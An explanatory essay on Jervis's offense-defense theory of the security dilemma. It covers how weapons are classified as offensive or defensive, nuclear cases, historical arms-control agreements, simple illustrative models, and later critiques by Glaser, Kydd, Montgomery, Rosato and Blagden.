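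Ukraine was in that position after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The Biden administration said at first that it would supply only "defensive" weapons, according to RAND's *The Escalation Fixation* (2022). Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, replied that for his country there should be no difference between defensive and offensive weapons, as Lawrence's *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2022) recorded. Defense Priorities' *A defensive approach to Ukraine military aid* (2024) still proposed drawing the line, by sending air defenses, antitank mines, material for fortifications, short-range artillery and small drones, but no tanks or long-range missiles and few types of aircraft.

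Part of this disagreement is about words. The Conversation's *Purely defensive weapons* distinguishes two meanings of "defensive weapon", one that actively defends something and one that cannot help an aggressor in any way. Almost any weapon can meet the first definition. The German army, for example, retreated from the Soviet Union with much the same weapons it had used to invade. According to the article, no weapon meets the second definition. The rest of the disagreement is about policy. Defense Priorities thought its package would put Ukraine in a good position to trade some land for a ceasefire, but if Ukraine were determined to recover that land, it would need offensive forces.

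### Why nuclear weapons reverse the labels

A system that shields a city from conventional weapons is about as defensive as anything can be, but Jervis argued that the same system is offensive when the weapons are nuclear. Each side's safety from nuclear attack depends on its ability to retaliate. A state that could shield its people from retaliation would be free to threaten or attack, so the shield endangers the other side.

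Weapons aimed at cities become defensive for the same reason. Retaliation would be so terrible that a state can credibly threaten to use them only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies, not to make another country give up a province.

| System | What it does | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defenses around cities | Protect the population from retaliation | Offensive |
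| Missile defenses around missile fields | Protect the ability to retaliate | Defensive |
| Hardened silos and warning systems | Protect the ability to retaliate | Defensive |
| Highly accurate warheads | Destroy the other side's missiles before launch | Offensive |
| Land-based missiles | Retaliate against cities or strike first at missiles | Both |
| Missile submarines | Retaliate against cities | Defensive |
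| Antisubmarine forces | Find and sink the other side's missile submarines | Offensive |

Small technical differences can turn a defensive weapon into an offensive one. Several warheads that all fall on the same target help a missile get through a city's defenses, which preserves the ability to retaliate. If each warhead can hit a separate target, one missile can destroy several enemy missiles. Suppose destroying a silo takes two warheads. An attacker with one warhead per missile needs 200 missiles to destroy 100. With ten warheads per missile, it needs only 20.

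Land-based missiles leave two peaceful states in the ordinary security dilemma, because each side's missiles can destroy the other's. With submarines, offense and defense are separate. The hard part of destroying a missile submarine is finding it, which is mainly the job of antisubmarine forces, not other missile submarines. Each side can therefore build as many missile submarines as it likes without the other having to respond. A state that wanted to show restraint could give up antisubmarine research and procurement. By the same reasoning, any technology that made submarines easy to find, including AI, would be offensive.

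Jervis saw two difficulties with this. First, a state can't be sure its own submarines are safe unless it studies how an enemy might find them, which is the research it would be giving up. Second, American planners expected to need antisubmarine forces to protect shipping from Soviet attack submarines in a long European war. He thought the United States could, with difficulty, design forces for that task that did not threaten Soviet missile submarines, or it could decide that Soviet confidence in those submarines was worth giving up the task.

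Jervis also considered a broader objection. If a nuclear war could consist of limited strikes on selected military targets, a state would want many accurate weapons just to answer such strikes in kind, and it could use the same weapons to coerce. Half the benefit of relying on submarines would then be lost. He answered that neither side could risk a limited strike unless it was confident the other would keep to the same limits, so the United States could protect itself by insisting that any nuclear war would escalate out of control. This protection was weak because it depended on what Soviet leaders believed and on every later American government saying the same thing.

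One of Jervis's supporting points is also out of date. In 1978 he said that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, but the American Trident II, in service since 1990, can threaten hardened silos. Submarines still cannot use it to find other submarines, so his central argument holds. However, a rival with most of its missiles on land now has reason to fear submarines too.

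### Four attempts at agreement

Few treaties have put these distinctions into practice. Jervis offered two possible reasons, and history has examples of both. States may not want to guarantee each other's security, or they may be unable to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

The Washington naval agreements of 1922 avoided the second problem. They limited Japanese ships and American bases so that neither fleet could fight well near the other's home, and this worked without anyone having to decide whether a battleship was offensive. The United States refused to limit its fortifications in Hawaii, arguing that they posed no threat to Japan. Until 1930, Japan could also build unlimited numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific.

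When negotiators used numbers to tell offensive forces from defensive ones, the result depended on where they set the limits. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States offered Japan 60 percent of its own strength in heavy cruisers, and Japan wanted 70. The Japanese spokesman said that the ten percent difference would make it possible for America to attack. As a rough illustration, if America had 100 cruisers and Japan had 60, the Americans could lose up to 40 on the crossing and still arrive with at least equal numbers, but if Japan had 70, they could lose only 30. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's control of its home waters.

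The arrangement also depended on Japan wanting only to be safe at home. When Japan tried to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in 1941, American forces at a well-defended base in the Philippines could have cut its sea routes to them, so no division of ships and bases could have satisfied both countries.

At the Geneva conference in 1932, governments tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Delegates from 60 countries attended, and the American delegation called for abolishing all offensive weapons, according to Arming All Sides' *Feminists take on the world*. Ter Borg (1992) writes in *Reducing Offensive Capabilities* that the main hope was to make a "lightning attack" impossible by banning the weapons it required. In April the conference asked commissions of experts to decide which weapons these were.

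Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the talks, thought it hopeless to try to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He said the answer depends on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister agreed and added that the only way to know the purpose of a country's arms was to inquire into its intentions. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still see that some things were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even without a fine line between the two.

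The experts came closer to Simon's view than the conference's failure suggests. Most countries agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack. Ter Borg blames the failure on the military experts of the major powers, who refused to accept the distinction fully because they wanted to save a handful of experimental tanks. Richardson, in *Problem of disarmament in British diplomacy, 1932-1934*, argues that the main obstacle was political. The treaty of 1919 had disarmed Germany, which now demanded equal rights, and no one could reconcile this demand with what France wanted. On either account, the conference did not fail because of Madariaga's objection. Even if the conference had produced a treaty, it would have had to bind Hitler, who went on to build the weapons the experts had identified.

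The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 applied the nuclear version of the distinction. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to deploy nationwide missile defenses, and from 1974 each could have one site with no more than 100 interceptors. The Americans chose to defend a missile field, and the Soviets chose to defend Moscow. By Jervis's scheme Moscow was the wrong choice, but 100 interceptors could not have saved it from a large attack, so the limit still left the city vulnerable to retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

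The talks on conventional forces in Europe began in 1989 with a mandate very close to the aim of 1932. Biddle reports that 23 states agreed to make it a priority to eliminate the ability to launch a surprise attack or start a large offensive. Jonathan Dean, a former American arms negotiator, wanted deep cuts in what he called "outreach weapons", such as tanks, artillery and attack aircraft, with more infantry, obstacles and minefields in their place. He feared that two equal forces full of tanks would still make each other very nervous. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted equal numbers first. He did not think a large number of tanks made the Soviet army offensive. He said that depended on what it did with them, where it kept their supplies, and what its doctrine and exercises revealed.

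The 1990 treaty drew on both views. It set equal limits for both alliances in each of five categories of equipment, which Lawrence describes as broadly those that can take the fight to the enemy.

| Category | Ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

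The treaty set no limits on mines, antitank missiles or surface-to-air missiles. Governments had agreed on a list of weapons to limit, which they had failed to do in 1932. It is hard to say whether the list made war less likely, because the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing. Russia stopped complying in 2007 and left the treaty in 2023, while it was fighting in Ukraine with all five kinds of equipment the treaty limited.

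### Whether use matters more than weapons

Writing such a list is harder than it looks. Biddle, an American specialist in military strategy, asked whether a tracked, turreted, armored vehicle with a gun of about 75 millimeters is a tank. If so, the category includes both a Soviet infantry carrier of the 1980s and the main Soviet tank of the Second World War. Ranking weapons by firepower is also difficult because the result depends on how firepower is measured. Artillery looks more offensive if the measure is the weight of shells fired, but tanks do if it is the chance of a kill per shot.

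His survey also covered a deeper objection from the political scientist Jonathan Shimshoni. People who sort weapons into offensive and defensive types assume that a weapon which helps a platoon defend a trench also helps a country defend itself. But a defending country often wins by attacking at particular places, and an invader spends much of a campaign on the defensive. For example, a machine gun can help an invasion by defending the flank of the advancing army. Clausewitz had made a related point in the nineteenth century, when he called a purely passive defense absurd and said that the strength of defense lay in the counterattack.

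In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) proposed a theory in which strategic and tactical choices, more than technology, determine whether attack or defense has the advantage. It outperformed the orthodox version in his tests. He applied the idea to Ukraine in *Is There a Difference Between ‘Offensive’ and ‘Defensive’ Weapons?* (2022), arguing that determination and tactics matter more than the mix of weapons. Shiping Tang, another critic of offense-defense theory, has argued that nearly all weapons can be used for both attack and defense, so governments should look at each other's strategies instead.

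A formula from 1916 shows how much the use of a force can matter. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that every combatant can see and fire at every opponent, and derived that a force's fighting power grows with the square of its numbers. If two equally effective forces of sizes A and B fight to the finish and A is larger, the winner has √(A² − B²) combatants left.

Suppose two countries have 100 identical tanks each. One keeps its tanks together, and the other splits them into two groups of 50, too far apart to help each other. Under Lanchester's equations, the concentrated force destroys the first group and has √(100² − 50²), or about 87, tanks left. It then destroys the second group and finishes with about 71. Biddle warns that tests of these equations against real battles have been inconclusive and that the equations describe whole campaigns badly, so the exact numbers mean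 little. But equal ceilings like those of 1990 plainly leave a great deal to depend on where each side puts its forces.

Offensive and defensive forces may still be distinguishable. If the difference lies in how forces are used, a government can try to observe their use. The Diplomat's *AirSea Battle, A2/AD and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2013) took this approach to the United States and China. It accepted that many of their weapons were ambiguous and compared the two countries' concepts for using them. It concluded that even a partial understanding of the American concept was enough to show that the concept called for offensive action.

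States can also choose a posture that rivals can easily recognize as defensive. In the 1980s several European writers proposed "nonprovocative" defenses for West Germany. Most would have replaced massed tanks with infantry spread out in depth and armed with short-range antitank weapons. They played down counterattack, partly because the Soviets could hardly have distinguished a force meant for counterattack from one meant for invasion.

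The hardest problem for the posture argument is that, if Clausewitz was right that a strong defense depends on counterattack, the postures easiest to recognize as defensive are also weaker than they could be. Some proposals compromised by keeping a mobile armored reserve in the rear, which made the defense stronger but harder to recognize as defensive. More radical advocates answered that accurate modern weapons would inflict unacceptable losses on any force that advanced, whether it was invading or counterattacking, so a defender would lose little by staying put.

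A posture can also change much faster than an arsenal. A country without tanks needs years to build an armored force, and its neighbors can watch it happen. A country that already has tanks but keeps them far from the border, along with their fuel and bridging equipment, may be able to move them forward in weeks. Neighbors who rely on posture for warning therefore have to watch more closely and have less time to act.

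## The four worlds that the two variables produce

Jervis combined the offense-defense balance and offense-defense differentiation in a table of four possible worlds. Both variables put states at risk in the world he called "doubly dangerous", and both make states safer in the one he called "doubly stable". In the other two worlds, the variables have opposite effects.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
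|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states may be able to be safe at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning of attack | Doubly stable |

### A model behind the table

A small illustrative model, which does not come from Jervis's article, gives the same four results. Let D be a state's spending on forces that can defend it, and O its rival's spending on forces that can attack. The state is safe if D is at least k × O, where k is again the cost ratio.

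If offensive and defensive forces look alike, every dollar counts as both defense (D) and offense (O). Two armed states that spend x and y are then both safe only if x ≥ ky and y ≥ kx. As before, these conditions can't both hold when k is above 1.

If offensive and defensive forces differ, states buy O and D separately. Both states can then be safe at any k by building no offense. k matters only when one of them rearms, because the other must match 10 units of new offense with 10k units of defense.

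The table below shows what happens when an unarmed state faces a rival with forces worth 10 that can attack.

| | k = 3 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | The state needs 30. The rival then needs 90, the state 270, and so on | The state needs 5. The rival then needs only 2.5 and already has 10, so both are safe |
| **Forces differ** | The state needs 30 of pure defense, which does not threaten the rival | The state needs 5 of pure defense, which does not threaten the rival |

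So differentiation determines whether a state's reply endangers its rival, and k determines how much the reply costs.

### When offense has the advantage and forces look alike

In the doubly dangerous world, a state that wants only safety has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and it has reason to use them the same way, because attacking is the best way to protect what it has. Suppose k is 3 and two states have forces worth 10 each. Each would need 30 to be safe, so either can conquer the other by attacking first. Jervis expected this world to have arms races, crises that turn into wars, and frequent conquests. States would grow and shrink quickly, and a state could hardly keep its size without trying to expand.

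Jervis knew of no case that fits this world completely, but thought Europe before the First World War came close. Leaders believed attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures. Britain and Germany, in many ways natural allies, became enemies, though he blamed much of this on German policy. He also admitted that his theory cannot easily explain how the same powers got through a series of earlier crises without war. This is a serious gap, because the pressure to strike first should have been present in those crises too.

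In the nuclear version of this world, each side relies on vulnerable weapons aimed at the other's vulnerable weapons, and both sides understand this. In the 1950s the weapons were vulnerable, but leaders did not recognize the problem. Many people assumed that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence had stringent requirements, especially for forces based close to the enemy. Jervis thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had seen the problem, since they would have felt more pressure to strike first. When they later understood it, they had a reason to replace the vulnerable bombers and missiles.

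Jervis warned that both sides could recreate this world by relying on land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads. In the model, if it again takes two warheads to destroy a silo, 100 missiles with one warhead each can destroy 50 others, so k, counted in missiles instead of dollars, is 0.5 and defense has the advantage. With ten warheads each, they can destroy 500, which raises k to 5 and gives offense a large advantage.

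### When defense has the advantage and forces look alike

Jervis writes that most periods of history have been closest to this world. Fortifications and obstacles usually made attack harder than defense. But states rarely relied on fortifications alone, and the armies and mobile guns they added could also support an attack.

In this world, states cannot learn much about each other from the kinds of weapons they buy, but they can learn something from how much they buy. Suppose k is 0.5 and a rival has forces worth 10. A state needs 5 to be safe and more than 20 to conquer the rival. If it stops at 7, it is safe and clearly too weak to conquer the rival. If it builds 25, the rival has reason to worry.

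Even then the rival may be wrong about the motive. Jervis pointed out that a state with unusually large forces might only be insecure. An insecure state will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and build more if they confront it. When the defense is strong, governments can respond slowly and with restraint, which gives them time to learn the state's motive. The two sides can avoid an arms race if they are roughly equal in power, neither demands too much security, and neither gains by striking first.

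Jervis put two nuclear cases in this world. In one, both sides have well-protected missiles with single warheads and believe that a limited nuclear war is impossible. In the other, both prepare for limited strikes, so each side's means of preserving the status quo could also help change it. He thought defense would usually keep the advantage even then, because it is easier to deter a state from taking something than to make it give something up.

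### When offense has the advantage but forces differ

States can be in danger of conquest without being in a security dilemma. In the model, a peaceful state can always buy forts that threaten nobody, so two peaceful states have no reason to frighten each other. But if k is 3, the forts cost three times as much as the forces that can overcome them. An aggressor can exploit this, so its neighbors' safety depends on how early they see it arming.

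Suppose two states can each build forces worth 10 a year, and one of them spends a year building offensive forces.

| | k = 3 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense the other state needs | 30 | 5 |
| Time it takes to build from nothing | 3 years | 6 months |
| Defense it must already have if it reacts at once | 20 | None |
| Defense it must already have if it notices only at the end of the year | 30 | 5 |

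When k is 0.5, the defender can wait six months after the aggressor begins preparing before it starts its own preparations. When k is 3, it would have to start two years before the aggressor does, and no inspector can report preparations that have not started. The defender therefore needs substantial defenses at all times, as well as good warning.

Even that may not be enough. If the aggressor builds for a second year, the defender needs 60, but a state that began with 20 and reacted at once has only 40. Unless it is much richer than the aggressor or has allies, it cannot keep up by building defenses. It may decide instead to buy offensive weapons and attack before the aggressor is ready. Jervis accepted that a status-quo state might attack first if the offense had enough of an advantage.

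He was more hopeful about a smaller advantage. If k is 1.2, the defender needs 12 against the first year's 10, so standing defenses of 2 are enough if it reacts at once. Peaceful states could then buy defensive forces and wait for warning. They would still have to watch each other closely, and some of their suspicions would be false.

In Jervis's nuclear example, both sides keep their missiles on submarines but have become very good at finding each other's submarines. He thought this unlikely. A peaceful state could show restraint by not hunting the other side's submarines, but it would be tempted to hunt them anyway so that its people's safety didn't depend only on the enemy's fear of retaliation. A government that knows it would never exploit such an advantage may also assume that its rival knows this. Two peaceful states could then frighten each other even though both could have chosen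 harmless forces. Differentiation lets states escape the security dilemma only if they choose forces that do not threaten others.

### When defense has the advantage and forces differ

In the doubly stable world, a peaceful state has no reason to buy offensive forces, and an aggressor has to reveal itself by buying them. Its neighbors can then respond by buying less defense than it bought offense. With k at 0.5, they need only 5 units for every 10. States don't have to race to arm, and they gain nothing by striking first in a crisis.

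Jervis thought that a large enough defensive advantage would remove security problems. States would rely more on nonmilitary means of influence, and the existing distribution of territory and other valued things would probably freeze. That is good for states satisfied with what they have, but the defensive advantage would stop a state with a just claim to lost land from retaking it by force, just as it would stop an aggressor.

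The nuclear version requires that both superpowers rely on submarines the other cannot find and that neither takes limited nuclear strikes seriously. Jervis thought that even then, states could fight below the nuclear level and would face security dilemmas over interests outside their own territory.

### What the table leaves out

The table gives each variable only two values, although both are matters of degree. Suppose a fraction s of what each state spends on defense could also support an attack. The two conditions then become x ≥ ksy and y ≥ ksx, so two armed states can both be safe if k × s is 1 or less. In the upper row of Jervis's table s is 1, and in the lower row it is 0. If k is 3, both states can be safe without purely defensive forces, as long as no more than a third of their spending could support an attack. The cheaper attack is, the smaller that share has to be.

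Two columns also leave out the cases between a strong offensive advantage and a strong defensive one, where Bressler and colleagues found their worst outcomes. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when the balance is neutral and offensive forces differ from defensive ones. If he is right, the doubly stable world is not the best place to prove peaceful intentions.

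The model also simplifies by including only two states. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, proposed that scholars stop looking for a single offense-defense balance, because the balance may differ for the world, for a region and for each pair of states. In the 1990s, for example, Vietnam could have invaded Cambodia but not China.

The number of possible enemies matters too. Suppose n equally strong states have forces that look alike, and each fears that all the others will attack it together. Each is safe only if k is at most 1/(n − 1). A k of 0.5 is low enough for three states but not for four. Winston Churchill, while in charge of the British navy, worried that even small countries' battleships might join an enemy's fleet. "It is sport to them", he said of their navies. "It is death to us." Jervis concluded that states can hardly all be safe unless they expect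 to have allies and face only a few enemies at once.

Having allies creates a different problem, because a state may have to attack in order to protect them. After the First World War, France had promised to protect countries in Eastern Europe, and it could do so only by attacking Germany. Suppose k is 0.5 and Germany has forces worth 20. If Germany sends half of them east, France needs more than 20 to break through. If Germany keeps them all at home, France needs more than 40. A French force of 30 could therefore help the allies without endangering Germany if Germany stayed at peace. Jervis thought such a balance possible but very hard to achieve, because governments usually calculate conservatively. Germany would want a margin of safety against the 30, and France would want more than 30 to be sure of success.

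The table does not separate what weapons can do from what leaders believe they can do. Jervis's closest example of the doubly dangerous world was the years before 1914, but he also wrote that the doubly stable world "would have existed" in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood their technology. France could have made its frontier almost impregnable, and even Germany, with enemies on both sides, could have protected itself with strong defenses. Instead, Germany adopted the Schlieffen Plan, which called for defeating France quickly and then turning on Russia.

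This claim is hard to reconcile with Jervis's statement in the same article that offensive and defensive forces in Europe could not be told apart for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. If so, a correct view of the technology would have shown leaders that defense had the advantage, but offensive and defensive forces would still have looked alike. The two claims are consistent only if leaders who understood the power of trenches and machine guns would have bought and arranged their forces differently, so that a neighbor could see they were for defense. The war is good evidence that defense had the advantage, but much weaker evidence that the forces could have been told apart, since Germany used trenches and machine guns to hold the parts of France it had invaded.

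## Whether a defensive posture can prove peaceful intentions

When some forces are useful for attack and others only for defense, Jervis expected peaceful states to recognize one another by the forces they buy. A revisionist state would lose a great deal by giving up offensive forces, because it could no longer take what it wants. A state that gives them up is therefore probably peaceful.

How much a defensive posture proves depends on what a revisionist state would have done in the same position. Suppose a government thinks its neighbor is equally likely to be peaceful or revisionist, and then sees it buy only defensive forces. If 90 percent of peaceful states and 10 percent of revisionist states would do the same, the chance that the neighbor is peaceful rises from 50 to 90 percent. If 80 percent of revisionist states would do it too, the chance rises only to 53 percent.

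Offensive forces can also be misleading evidence. Jervis saw no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked, all-out attack in Europe after 1950. They needed a large army to control Eastern Europe, but the one they deployed was larger than that required and was organized for an offensive. Western leaders had to assume the worst. The United States built larger nuclear forces with more options for using them, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. Jervis thought the Soviet posture lasted because few Soviet civilian leaders knew much about it and Brezhnev did not want to challenge the military. So it was not a considered choice by the government whose motives the West was trying to judge.

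### Greed and what others already know

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser kept Jervis's two variables but argued that motives also affect how severe the dilemma is. A greedier rival is harder to deter, so a peaceful state needs stronger forces against it. A state that isn't greedy may even want to take territory from a greedy rival to make itself safer. It then ranks the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than the Stag Hunt.

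States also judge each other's intentions by evidence other than arms. Belgium could not stop a French invasion by itself, but it has good political reasons to think that France will not invade. It therefore does not fortify their border, and France can buy tanks without frightening it.

Glaser also found a gap in Jervis's account of how suspicion grows. If every kind of state would buy the same weapons, the purchase gives a rival no new information about motives, so a rational rival should not become more suspicious. The American political scientist Andrew Kydd's solution was that the rival has reason to become more suspicious if it thinks the state might already feel safe, because a peaceful state that felt safe would not need the weapons.

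Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is greedy. It expects greedy states and frightened peaceful states to arm, but not peaceful states that feel safe. If it is sure that a peaceful state in this position would be frightened, its estimate stays at 30 percent when the state arms. If it thinks only half of peaceful states would be frightened, its estimate rises to 46 percent. A government that underestimates how much it frightens others will therefore tend to mistake their fear for greed.

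In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) applied the distinction between greedy and insecure states to American policy toward China and Russia. If a state can afford it, a defensive posture is attractive partly because it can stop a greedy rival without frightening an insecure one.

### Building trust in two rounds

Kydd also analyzed how two states can build trust when neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out his model with simple payoffs and tested it on people in a laboratory.

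Each state is either benign or hostile, and either cooperates or defects. Both types get −1 for cooperating alone and 0 if both states defect. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 for defecting alone, while a hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 for defecting alone. The level of trust, t, is the probability that the other state is benign. In a single round, a benign state does better by cooperating only if t is at least 50 percent.

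Kydd added an earlier round in which every payoff is multiplied by α. A hostile state that cooperates in this round loses α compared with defecting, whatever the other side does. In return, it has probability t of gaining 2 by exploiting a benign partner in the second round. It will therefore fake cooperation only if α is less than 2t.

A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α if the other also cooperates and loses α if it does not. It also gains 2 in the second round if the other is benign. Cooperating is worthwhile if αt − α(1 − t) + 2t is at least zero, where t is the level of trust. When t is below 50 percent, α must therefore be at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

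| Initial trust (t) | Smallest α that a hostile state will not fake | Largest α that a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |

Between these limits, benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so each side learns the other's type from that round. Similarly, a proposed arms cut has to be small enough that a benign state could survive if the other side cheated, but large enough that an aggressor would rather keep its weapons.

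Kydd concluded that benign states can always find such a signal, however little they trust each other at first. With these payoffs, a suitable α always exists. But the range of suitable values becomes very narrow when trust is low, and no government can measure the stakes of an arms cut to the nearest hundredth.

In the experiment, cooperation worked best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but the effect was much smaller. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain about each other, and pairs of benign players often still competed. Low initial trust made cooperation much harder, contrary to Kydd's argument. Governments, unlike laboratory subjects, have advisers, intelligence services and years to decide. Still, the results suggest that a signal can be good evidence without persuading the people who receive it.

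### Montgomery's narrow conditions

The signals in Kydd's model work only at intermediate stakes, and Montgomery reached a similar conclusion about the offense-defense balance. He started from the problem that a peaceful state often has to make itself more vulnerable to show its motives. He argued that a defensive advantage does not help, because it encourages all states to buy defensive forces, whatever their motives. Many scholars had thought that states could show their motives most easily when offensive and defensive forces differ and defense has the advantage.

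Suppose again that a rival initially thinks a state is equally likely to be peaceful or greedy, and that offensive and defensive forces differ.

| Balance | Peaceful states that buy only defense | Greedy states that buy only defense | Chance that a state buying only defense is peaceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive advantage | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Offensive advantage | 10% | 2% | 83% |

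Restraint would be convincing when offense has the advantage, but it is then so dangerous that few peaceful states risk it. When defense has the advantage, restraint is safe and common but proves little, so a state has to make large concessions to reveal its motives. In the earlier example of forces that look alike, with k at 0.5 and a rival's forces worth 10, a state needed 5 for safety and more than 20 for conquest. If it cut its forces from 15 to 10, it would give up neither its safety nor any real chance of conquest, so a greedy state could make the same cut.

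That is why Montgomery required a neutral offense-defense balance as well as offensive forces that differ from defensive ones. Under these conditions, a peaceful state can replace offensive forces with defensive ones at little risk, while a greedy state that did so would give up a real chance of conquest.

This condition is hard to meet. Scholars disagree about how to measure the balance, so a government could hardly be sure that it was neutral. Kydd's model gives more reason for optimism, because states can choose the size of a gesture but usually can't choose the balance. If buying forts proves nothing, a state can try some other concession.

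Tang and Montgomery (2007) debated uncertainty and reassurance in *Correspondence*. Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that Tang later distinguished offense from defense by posture instead of by weapon. If Tang is right, the first half of Montgomery's condition may hold more often than a comparison of weapons would suggest. But observers then have to judge plans and deployments, which a government can disguise more easily than its stock of tanks.

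### Three attempts at reassurance

Montgomery illustrated his argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies.

In 1906 Britain's new Liberal government cut that year's battleship program from four ships to three, hoping to encourage wider arms limits. Germans could easily see this as an attempt to preserve British superiority cheaply, and in 1908 Germany increased its own program. Britain could not have made a much more convincing offer without risking its sea lanes.

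Khrushchev's cuts were far larger. Between 1955 and 1958 the Soviet Union announced reductions of more than two million men, and in January 1960 Khrushchev announced another 1.2 million. But he also said that nuclear missiles were making large armies less necessary, so a leader with aggressive aims might have made the same cuts. U.S. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said in 1956 that he would rather have the soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs. Khrushchev suspended the 1960 cuts during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

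Americans had some reason to doubt that Khrushchev's intentions were peaceful. Snyder (1988) used the term "offensive detente" for the school of thought that dominated Soviet strategy under Khrushchev and Brezhnev. He described it as an attempt to balance the interests of the military-industrial complex, party militants and the intelligentsia. Khrushchev wanted a more stable world, but he also pressed Kennedy hard when he thought the new president was weak, and cutting troops was consistent with both aims.

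Gorbachev gave up forces that an aggressor would have wanted to keep. Under a 1987 treaty banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without waiting for a Western concession. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings, which an army that meant only to defend would have had little use for.

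This case fits Montgomery's view that a state must make large concessions to reveal peaceful motives when defense has the advantage, but it fits less well with his view that such concessions must endanger the state. Soviet nuclear forces still made an invasion almost unthinkable, so Gorbachev could give up a great deal in Europe without exposing his country to conquest. The losses were political, as Soviet control of Eastern Europe collapsed within a year.

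It is also hard to know how much of the West's trust came from the arms cuts, because Gorbachev was releasing dissidents, loosening limits on emigration and opening up public debate at the same time. Snyder attributed the change in foreign policy to the need for economic reform and to the interests of the intelligentsia, Gorbachev's main supporters. Both gave him reasons to want lasting cooperation with the West, and Western governments could see those reasons without assessing Soviet forces.

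### When fear is not the main cause

An earlier Soviet shift to a defensive posture might not have ended the Cold War. Jervis concluded in 2001 that the root of the conflict was at best a clash of social systems, although some parts of it were security dilemmas. American leaders would have been glad to freeze the existing distribution of territory and influence. Soviet leaders thought communism would inevitably spread and that they had a duty to help it spread. At Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that trying to stop communist ideas from spreading would make conflict between their countries inevitable.

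This disagreement could continue even if neither side was planning an invasion. The United States tried to reduce Soviet influence because it did not believe the existing situation could last. Its motives were mostly defensive, but its efforts to exploit opportunities looked the same as expansion. Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides may be willing to give up expansion in exchange for safety, but shifts in power, technology or events beyond their control make mutual safety impossible.

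Some governments may also be impossible to reassure. Stalin regarded the Western powers as inherently hostile, and he needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. Jervis could not imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons.

Jervis found more of a security dilemma in the arms race itself. After the mid-1960s, fear of inferiority drove both governments more than hope of gain. He thought more empathy and ingenuity could have eased the competition in nuclear arms, and especially the competition in conventional arms in Europe. A defensive Soviet posture would therefore have saved money and reduced fear, but the struggle for influence in the Third World would have continued.

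### Two stronger rejections

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concluded that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. He argued that structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power, fits the record from 1871 to 1990 better than offense-defense theory does.

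Part of this argument holds even if offensive and defensive forces differ. Yoder and Haynes find a "Goldilocks problem" in both Montgomery's and Rosato's work. Cooperation is too dangerous even for benign states when states are insecure or distrustful, but when it is safe, hostile states cooperate too and wait for a better opportunity. Offensive realists, who expect states to seek as much power as they can, usually add the premise that states cannot meaningfully distinguish offensive from defensive forces. Keir Lieber, for example, argued that attackers and defenders both need mobility and firepower, and that a state bent on attack will find a use for almost any military technology.

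A government may not need to be certain of another's intentions, though Rosato is right that it never can be. In the game above, a benign state does better by cooperating once it thinks there is an even chance that the other is benign. Glaser warned that assuming the worst under uncertainty can lead to overly competitive policies. Yoder and Haynes went further and called offensive realism "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational states. They thought it might still describe real leaders, who, like the subjects in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory, may remain distrustful despite good evidence. Anarchy alone also cannot explain why great powers compete much more fiercely at some times than at others, which was Jervis's original question.

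Blagden accepts more of Jervis's theory. He agrees that the ease of attack affects whether rivals go to war, because a state with reasons to fight still has to judge whether an attack would succeed with acceptable losses. For example, German forces conquered France in 1940 but could not conquer Britain across the English Channel. But Blagden denies that two states can reliably escape the security dilemma by adopting defensive postures. An aggressor has a reason to look peaceful, and a state that is defensive today may use its forces to attack later.

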